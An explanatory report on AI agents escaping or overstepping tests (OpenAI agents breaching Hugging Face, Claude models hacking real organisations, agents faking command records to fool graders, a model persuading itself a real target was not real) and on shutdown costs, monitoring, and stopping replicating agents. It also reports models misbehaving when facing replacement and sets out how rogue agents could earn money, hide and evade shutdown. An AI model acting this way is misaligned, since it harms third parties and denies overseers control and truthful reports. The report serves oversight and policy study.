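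The person deciding whether to halt a test can't easily separate the halt from everything it might set off. They may expect it to lead to an investigation that could hold up the company's most important training run for weeks, and that prospect can influence the decision. We don't know whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way on June 27, but the incentive exists at any company that is racing its competitors. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders are expected to pause activity they can't quickly explain.

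Quarantining the model also made some of the evidence unavailable. Wijk and colleagues could not run the experimental model to see how it behaved in other situations, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI can reverse this loss as long as it keeps the weights.

### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest case dated from April. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, although the prompt told the models they had no access. The models did not exploit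 any unknown flaw to get out.

The models therefore had some excuse for treating real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but persuaded itself that it wasn't. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. This might indicate improvement, but three models in three different scenarios are too few to tell.

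Anthropic also took months to notice the problem and then acted within a day, halting all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began the review. It says Claude did not copy itself out. The two affected organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions, so nobody would have told Anthropic about them if it hadn't looked.

In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, also after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Fortune (2026) identifies the testing firm as Irregular, the same firm as in the Anthropic case, so the two cases are weaker evidence of a general problem than two unrelated failures would be. Google knew by July of three similar intrusions by its Gemini model, but Willison (2026) notes that it disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

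Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a general rate of dangerous behaviour. In AISI's hacking test, described earlier, the figure was 10 runs in 122. Which cases become known also depends on which companies search their records and what they choose to publish. METR has listed 44 cases of agents faking results, escaping from tests or doing things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

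### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read unredacted records of about 1,300 agent runs, which is unusually good access for outsiders. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or how well the company responded. Wijk and colleagues therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but the account of how OpenAI noticed and stopped the agents comes from OpenAI itself.

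OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published findings, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in.

The records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One analysis agent did not make clear that an attacking agent had behaved deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but say they might have missed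 it.

Agents could also tamper with the evidence. In about 7% of the records, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The examples were small tests meant to fool the automated grader, not people. But an agent that wanted to mislead its overseers could use the same technique, so a company can't assume that its record of an agent's actions is complete. The investigators found the agents' written reasoning very frank, however, and the agents showed little interest in altering it.

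### METR's inspections

In May 2026, two months before the incident, METR published a broader assessment, the Frontier Risk Report. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

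METR thought a small rogue deployment was possible partly because the agents were good at software engineering. They could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, particularly when progress was easy to check. On hard tasks, they also routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

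The same agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need to survive an investigation. They also had to reason in written language to do difficult work. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring from the position of a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's private notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if Anthropic had been monitoring those as well. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring without being caught, because they have to plan in writing that the company can read.

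This argument holds only where the company is monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on the ExploitGym tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

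The July agents weren't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started their runs, but they are the closest thing to a real test of METR's conclusions. Once OpenAI treated the problem as a company-wide emergency, it stopped the agents and removed the access they had gained, as METR would have expected. The July 5 response was also an active investigation, but the agents were back within three days. Its leaders were trying to repair a server and didn't know there was a group of cooperating agents to look for. METR's reassurance therefore depends on the company understanding what it has to shut down.

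METR's May finding was also about the models of early 2026, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The finding rested partly on the agents' weakness at strategy and stealth, so more capable models would undermine it even if the companies' monitoring stayed just as good. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's second such report, notes that Anthropic also raised its own risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low".

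## What happened when models in use were switched off

OpenAI's customers lost nothing when the company halted its experimental model in July 2026, because none of them had used it. To learn how much more disruptive a shutdown is when people depend on the model, we need cases in which people lost a model they were using. There have been several, though nearly all had causes other than a model behaving dangerously.

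People can depend on one model, on one company, or on AI as a whole, but only the loss of a single model has been tested well. A user who loses one model can usually choose another from the same company. Switching companies takes longer, since a customer may need a new contract, software connections and security approvals. If all AI services stopped, people would have to do the work themselves or leave it undone.

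| Case | What people lost | For how long | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | One company's chatbot | Four weeks | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | One model in ChatGPT | A few days, for paying users | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | One model in ChatGPT | Permanently | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from February 2026 | One company's models | Meant to be permanent, after a six-month phase-out | Rivals' models |
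| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | One model in two versions | 18 days for most users | Older Claude models and rivals' models |

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both versions.

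Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to check users' nationality. American users lost access too, although the government had not asked for that.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could do the same things. If that is right, the stop averted very little harm. It may still have been justified, because overseers who can stop a model with little disruption should sometimes stop a harmless one. Anthropic also objected to the procedure, because the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

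For most customers, the documented effects were an inconvenience. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but customers could still choose Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports that agents on the company's website platform moved automatically to Opus 4.8 and stayed there after Fable returned unless a customer switched them back. Some customers may have left them there because they found the older model good enough or hadn't noticed the change.

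Security teams had more to lose, because companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt would shorten the already brief time they had to do this. The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows which flaws the teams would have found. It also varied between companies. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, a weak source, says that some of Anthropic's security partners kept an earlier preview of Mythos throughout. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports the view that companies running industrial equipment didn't need Mythos, since ordinary language models could already do much of their security teams' tedious work.

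Two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift it. In their letter, they denied that any real risk justified the ban. They may have been right, but people who benefit from a technology have reason to play down its danger, and these executives were already doing so when the model was five days old.

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, thought the immediate impact was limited because Fable had been live for only three days. Few people had built their work around it by then, and those who had could go back to models that were the best available a week earlier. On the scale from the earlier illustration, where the loss from a stop is 10 if nobody depends on the model and 60 if people do, this case was probably much closer to 10.

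It gives little evidence about withdrawing a model that companies have used for a year. By then they may have adapted their instructions and checks to how it behaves, and may use it for work that no older model can do. Gartner warned that work needing the strongest model might go back to people rather than to a weaker model. It also noted that most business contracts do not cover a government suspending a model.

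The stop was not fully reversible either. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. This made Fable slightly less useful when users got it back on July 1.

Anthropic complied with the order, but it apparently would not have withdrawn the model otherwise. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei had grounds to refuse if the danger was as small as Anthropic says. Still, the government needed legal force even though this withdrawal was about as cheap as anyone could expect for a commercial model.

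### GPT-4o and its users

Users had known GPT-4o for much longer than Fable. It had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months when OpenAI removed it from the menu on August 7, 2025, the day GPT-5 launched. Other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so few businesses lost anything. Individual users protested, and many described the model as a friend or a partner. By the next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring it back for paying subscribers.

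Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign. Some users had built the model into their work, while others had formed an emotional bond with it. Lai also found that by removing the choice, OpenAI helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Everyone in the sample cared enough to post, so the study is better evidence of why people protested than of how common such attachment was.

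OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. A group that size can complain loudly in public even if nearly everyone else is indifferent.

There were reasons to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI had rolled back an update that made the model too flattering. In November, seven lawsuits accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. The users who wanted the model back would dispute these allegations. But if a model harms people by flattering them and encouraging them to rely on it, the same behaviour will also create its most committed defenders.

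OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some of those users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Users' attachment to the model had delayed its withdrawal by six months. During those months the model was no longer the default and only paying users could select it, which probably reduced the opposition.

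### When people worry about the model itself

Users' attachment to a model is a reason to keep it running for their sake. Some people also think a model might have interests of its own. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that the tension is moderately strong. Safety measures include confining systems, deceiving them in tests, altering them and shutting them down. Doing these things to a person or an animal would require a good justification, so doing them to an AI system that could be harmed might require one too.

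Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about this but acts on the possibility. It keeps the weights of retired models, interviews each model before retirement, and records any preferences the model expresses, though it does not promise to follow them. After retiring Claude Opus 3, the company kept it available to paying users and set up a blog for its writing. These measures do not oblige Anthropic to keep a model in service.

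Welfare should count less against pausing a model than against deleting it, because a model loses much less from a pause (if it can lose anything). Anthropic also gives a safety reason for its policy. Some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and a gentler retirement might give them less reason to misbehave. Concern for welfare could therefore make ordinary retirements easier. Welfare and safety conflict most sharply over permanent deletion, which overseers might most want for a model they believed could escape.

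Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. The law is far from granting such rights, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. Public opinion is less settled. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, a fifth of American adults believed that some AI system was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. A politician deciding whether to order a shutdown has to consider what voters believe about the system, even if those beliefs are wrong.

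### Italy's ban and shorter outages

Gartner said the Fable order was the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other products are built). Italy had come very close three years earlier. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until April 28.

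David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the code that programmers in Italy published on GitHub with the code from programmers elsewhere in Europe, before and after the ban. Their first paper, which covered more than 8,000 users, found that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so part of the recovery may have come from people who went back to ChatGPT.

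In their later paper, with more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps the beginners had been wasting time on wrong answers. The larger sample changed the result so much that the 50% figure is a poor basis for estimating dependence. ChatGPT was also only four months old and could not work through a long programming task by itself, so neither paper shows what programmers would lose today.

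Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that, during the ban, shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9% lower than shares in less exposed ones. Work lost during four weeks without a new chatbot can't explain a gap that large. Investors may have feared lasting restrictions, or something unrelated may have affected the same companies.

Outages provide evidence more often, and they are useful to researchers because they cut off all users without warning. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading declined during ChatGPT outages, particularly for companies with recent news. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to interpret that news and traded less without it, but the market kept working.

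A short outage can overstate or understate the losses from a long shutdown. Users have no time to arrange a substitute, as they might within a month, but they can put off some work until the service returns. We would learn more from measurements of companies that had handed whole jobs to agents and then lost access to them for a week. Such measurements are scarce, and the Fable withdrawal produced complaints and anecdotes rather than figures on output.

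### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The US military is the best example of a user with a deeply embedded model. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation limited how military agencies and defence contractors could use Anthropic's products (Fortune, 2026).

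Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A senior official told Axios that disentangling the military from it would be enormously painful. The president then ordered the Pentagon to phase Claude out within six months. Within hours of the order, US commanders were using Claude during strikes on Iran, according to the Wall Street Journal.

By mid-June, about 59% of the way through the six months, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). At that pace it would have finished in early August, a few weeks before the deadline, though the last workflows to move are often the hardest. The Pentagon announced this during a public quarrel and had a strong incentive to make leaving Anthropic look easy. It also didn't say how well the replacements worked.

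The Pentagon gave up a supplier but could still use rivals' models, so the phase-out is evidence about dependence on one company rather than on AI.

Rivals' models may not have been full substitutes for Anthropic's at every agency. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, and Bove reports that these included federal agencies. This was less than four months after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and some officials apparently cared more about that ability than about avoiding the company.

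A phase-out is less disruptive than an abrupt stop because it gives people time to find and test replacements. It would do little against a dangerous system, which would stay in service for the whole six months. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. In an emergency, the Pentagon would have had to drop all its Claude workflows in a day, possibly during a war, and the phase-out doesn't show how disruptive that would have been.

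### What a stop would cost the company

The person ordering a stop may also work for the company that loses money by it. Anthropic's stake is unusually easy to see because it published its accounts to prepare for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September, or about $185 million a day, which is twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would have lost about $3.3 billion in revenue if all its services, and not just Fable and Mythos, had been off for 18 days.

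Most of this revenue would disappear immediately. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (Ward, 2026) reports that customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Much of the spending would continue. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

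Anthropic could afford a short shutdown. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's commitments twice, though lenders might lend less to a company with no product. A long shutdown would be harder to afford, because about $447.5 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company therefore needs to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered, and even a pause in releasing better models could become a financial problem.

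These figures somewhat overstate how firmly Anthropic is committed, because it has termination rights, or conditions still to be met, on arrangements worth about $213.8 billion. But Ward notes that the total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments.

The revenue figures are a poor estimate of society's total loss from a shutdown. If customers switch to a rival, the rival gains most of what Anthropic loses, and the customers may hardly suffer. But a hospital could suffer badly from losing a service for which it paid very little. The figures better indicate how reluctant a developer will be to stop voluntarily, or to report evidence that might lead a government to order it to stop.

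Investors care about the precedent as well as the lost sales. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled how the June ban affected Anthropic's value. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it ended, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The ban mostly made bad outcomes look worse, and the forecast did not fully recover once Fable returned. This is one forecaster's model, but Anthropic also warned investors that the government could take similar action again.

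The same prospectus warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic does not conclude that it should slow down by itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that any slowdown would have to cover the whole industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company loses more by stopping alone than it would if its rivals stopped too, because its customers can go elsewhere. For the same reason, customers lose less when only one company stops.

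### Losing AI as a whole

Nobody has ever switched off all AI services at once, and the closest precedent is several failing together. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down within hours of each other. TechCrunch suggested that people switching from ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. A backup supplier doesn't protect a customer if both suppliers rely on the same network and it fails, or if too many other customers switch to the same backup.

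The second problem would be much worse in a long shutdown of a large developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic already pays significantly more for computing it buys at short notice than for capacity under long-term contracts, which suggests that little spare capacity is available. If Anthropic shut down, rivals could take on some of its customers, but probably not all of them in the same week unless they could also use Anthropic's idle chips.

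If no AI replaced a system that was switched off, people would have to do its work, and they may be worse at it than they were before they used AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain part of the decline, but the decline appeared within months even though the doctors were experienced.

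Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, those students scored 17% lower than the ones who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this effect.

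One study covers students who never learned a skill, the other covers doctors who may have stopped practising one, and neither covers the loss of a general-purpose agent. Both still suggest that losing a system can do harm that the Fable withdrawal was too short to reveal. People usually estimate what users would lose without a system by adding up what they gain from having it. That estimate is too low if users' own skill declines while they use the system. A clinic that switches its system off could then find fewer growths than it did before it bought one.

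## Engineering and legal studies of stopping a system that has spread

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to every copy that customers were using. Once copies are running on other people's computers, overseers have to find each one, identify the hardware's owner, and get that owner to act before the copy moves. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cut-off "technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, and a global one almost impossible. Most of the engineering and legal work concerns cases between these extremes.

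### Six steps and how they can fail

A Brown University paper, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the possible responses in the United States in order, each to be tried if the earlier ones fail. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
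| 2. Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
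| 6. Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

In July 2026 OpenAI could still stop its agents at the third step, because the agents' models ran on OpenAI's own servers. The fourth step is the first that depends on someone who neither made the system nor uses it.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might not work. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. People may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or threatening the right people, so they are not independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. For example, an agent that sends its operators false logs defeats the monitoring and removes the evidence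 they would need to justify any other step.

The paper's main example is an agent on leased servers. A developer licenses the weights of a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a *colocation* data centre, a building that houses computers for many customers. The licence says what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent, so the third step fails. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that look like consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent falsifies its logs.

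That leaves the data centre's operator, the network companies and the power supply. The operator seems the best hope, because it has the machines in its building and little reason to protect a customer whose software is attacking hospitals. A call from the FBI might well be enough. If the operator refuses, the authorities have to go to court, and the agent can carry on while they do.

Developers of closed models don't usually hand over their weights like this, but a firm that downloaded an open-weight model would be in much the same position. A more serious limitation is that the agent in the example stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work.

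### Cutting the power

According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity fast enough to stop a rogue AI agent. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency. The rules were also written when what happened inside a building was unlikely to hurt people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself to another site.

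Officials facing a national catastrophe might ignore the law. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system running on already identified hardware. In that case, a utility would probably want to see a valid order before disconnecting a large customer.

Even promptly disconnecting a data centre from the grid might not stop its computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. During a fault in northern Virginia in July 2024, grid voltage dipped several times in less than two minutes, and about 60 data centres automatically switched to backup supplies, taking roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid. Large sites commonly store enough diesel to run for a day or more and can have more delivered.

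For a disconnection to work, officials would therefore also need someone to turn off the generators. Anyone who could do that could probably have switched off the servers, which brings the problem back to the fourth step. Disconnecting many sites at once could also be dangerous. After the Virginia fault, so much demand disappeared that grid operators had to bring the voltage back down.

### Wider measures and wider damage

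Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classify kill switches by the level at which they work, from chips and buildings up to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation that can carry out the order, which is often not the developer. Each level offers narrow and broad actions. On a network, an engineer can block a single address or cut the connections among many. In a data centre, an engineer can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

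A broader action may reach copies that nobody has located, but it also cuts off more people unconnected to the incident. Both s and C therefore go up in the earlier formula, where the threshold for a stop is C/(sL). The figures below are invented, and L is again 1,000.

| Measure | C | s | Threshold p* | Net benefit if the system is certainly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the agent's known accounts | 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 90 |
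| Shut down the data centres where people have found it | 60 | 0.3 | 20% | 240 |
| Cut the power to a whole region | 400 | 0.6 | 67% | 200 |

The regional power cut is twice as likely to work as shutting down the data centres, but it is the worse choice even when the system is known to be dangerous. It averts 300 more in expected loss but costs 340 more. If L were 1,200, the power cut would be slightly better. Overseers therefore need some idea of how much harm the system could do, as well as how likely it is to be dangerous, before deciding how broadly to act.

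Partial success also achieves less against a system that replicates. Suppose a sweep removes 90% of the copies and the rest double every ten days. The population would return to its old size in about 33 days, or in about 66 days if the sweep removed 99%. A measure that leaves some copies running mainly delays regrowth, and its value depends on whether defenders can use the delay to fix the weaknesses the copies exploit.

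Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing the least disruptive action that will end the incident. To do this, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, who owns the relevant switch, how to contact them, and how to check that the action worked. A criminal using a commercial model through an ordinary account is fairly easy to deal with, but an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing is much harder because officials don't know where the incident is coming from.

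*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes a short list of emergency measures for stopping an AI system that has spread. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They suggest tracing a rogue system through its internet addresses, or with software that recognises AI-written text. To slow its spread, cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could check more strictly that their customers are human. Markets, power grids and supply chains could have circuit breakers, so that a failure in one place doesn't set off failures elsewhere.

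They consider the shutdown itself relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut it down once it has spread to personal computers. The options they offer for further research are turning off parts of the electrical grid, destroying electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and launching pervasive cyberattacks. These would do enormous harm, and the first two would also disable equipment that defenders need. Vermeer has explored a narrower but equally speculative possibility, AI agents that would hunt down the rogue ones.

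### METR's 2024 account of rogue replication

Such extreme measures would matter most against a large, self-supporting population of copies. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) examines how one might arise. In its account, a model's weights first leave the developer's control through theft, open release or self-exfiltration. The agents running on them then have to earn money, buy computing power and avoid the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier at any of these stages.

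METR considered whether agents could earn income through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. It estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of this market. At the rental prices Palisade later gave for a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, every $100 million would pay for roughly 5,500 to 11,000 copies to run for a year. But the 5% is an assumption, and agents would have to compete with established criminals for the same victims. They would also have to launder the money, which often gets human fraudsters caught.

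Agents have no legal identity, so they might find it hard to buy data-centre chips. METR thought agents could get round basic identity checks through shell companies, or buy gaming chips at retail. They could hide by dividing themselves among many small computer clusters that communicate through known anonymity tools. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these clusters hidden.

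The authors disagreed about how important the threat was. One reason to worry less is that human criminals can use the same weights to commit the same frauds. Another is that developers and governments would have far more computing power than the rogue agents. But police can arrest human criminals or deter them with prison, and neither works on software. A hidden population of agents might also do little harm at first and become dangerous when better open weights appear, so its early size could be a poor guide to the risk.

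Several parts of this account are more plausible now than in 2024. Agents have since installed working copies on machines they broke into, and a worm has used a few GPU machines to support agents on many ordinary ones. With stolen hardware, agents would not need the shell companies and could avoid much of the fraud. Nobody has tested whether agents could hide for months from people looking for them. METR's own inspections in early 2026 found agents weak at this sort of strategy and stealth, although METR expected them to improve quickly.

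### Open weights

Replication matters less if a model's weights are already widely available. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but people kept sharing the files, and by mid-March hobbyists were running versions of the model on laptops. Meta has since chosen to release many models openly.

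Developers of open-weight models can't recall or fix copies that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic restored Fable in July 2026, it added a filter that every user had to go through. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one or train the safeguards out. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that open models make early warning harder because people can run and modify them with little oversight.

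Still, a downloaded model does nothing until someone runs it, and most people who run open models use them for ordinary work. An agent based on an open model may be easy to stop if its operator cooperates. Many users also reach the largest open models through hosting companies because they lack the hardware to run them. If these companies stopped serving a model, most casual use might end within days. People who had kept their own copies could continue using it, and they would probably include those with the strongest reasons to do so.

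### Agents made of text

Some agents can spread without copying model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents whose identity lies mostly in text files: instructions, a character description and a memory of past actions. Such an agent can copy the files to another server and keep sending requests to the same commercial model, so the new server doesn't need a GPU. The files might take up a megabyte, compared with half a million megabytes for the weights of Kimi K2.6, so security software that watches for very large transfers would miss them.

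The agent is easier to stop in one way because it needs a company to answer its requests, and that company can close its account. But the company first has to pick out the agent's requests from those of millions of legitimate customers, and the agent may have accounts with several providers. It could also switch to an open-weight model on rented hardware, though it might then be less capable. As long as the best open models trail the best closed ones, a few companies can greatly hinder an agent like this, but they lose some of that power whenever open models improve.

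The post mentions Moltbunker, a project advertised as a way for agents to run and copy themselves on a network with no central gatekeeper. According to the post, Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

### What a botnet takedown involved

Defenders have experience with software that spreads across other people's computers. A *botnet* is a large group of infected machines that criminals control remotely. Most botnets take orders from a few servers, which police can seize. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, is more like an AI system that has spread, because its infected machines passed orders to one another. If a machine lost contact, it tried a list of 1,000 web addresses, which changed every week, until it found its operators again. By 2014 GameOver Zeus had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers,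 and American authorities put the losses at more than $100 million.

Police from more than ten countries worked with security companies and academic researchers to take down the network of infected machines. At the end of May 2014 they corrupted the lists that the machines used to find one another. A US court order also let them redirect the backup addresses to a server of their own. In July the US Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected machines were contacting only that server. The number of infected machines had fallen by just 31%, and the rest still had the criminals' software on them, but it no longer received the criminals' orders.

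This approach would fail against AI agents that don't need orders. A copy with its own weights and a goal can keep working after defenders cut it off from the other copies, so defenders would have to clean every infected machine. The University of Toronto worm is more like GameOver Zeus in this respect, because most of its agents rely on a few machines with GPUs.

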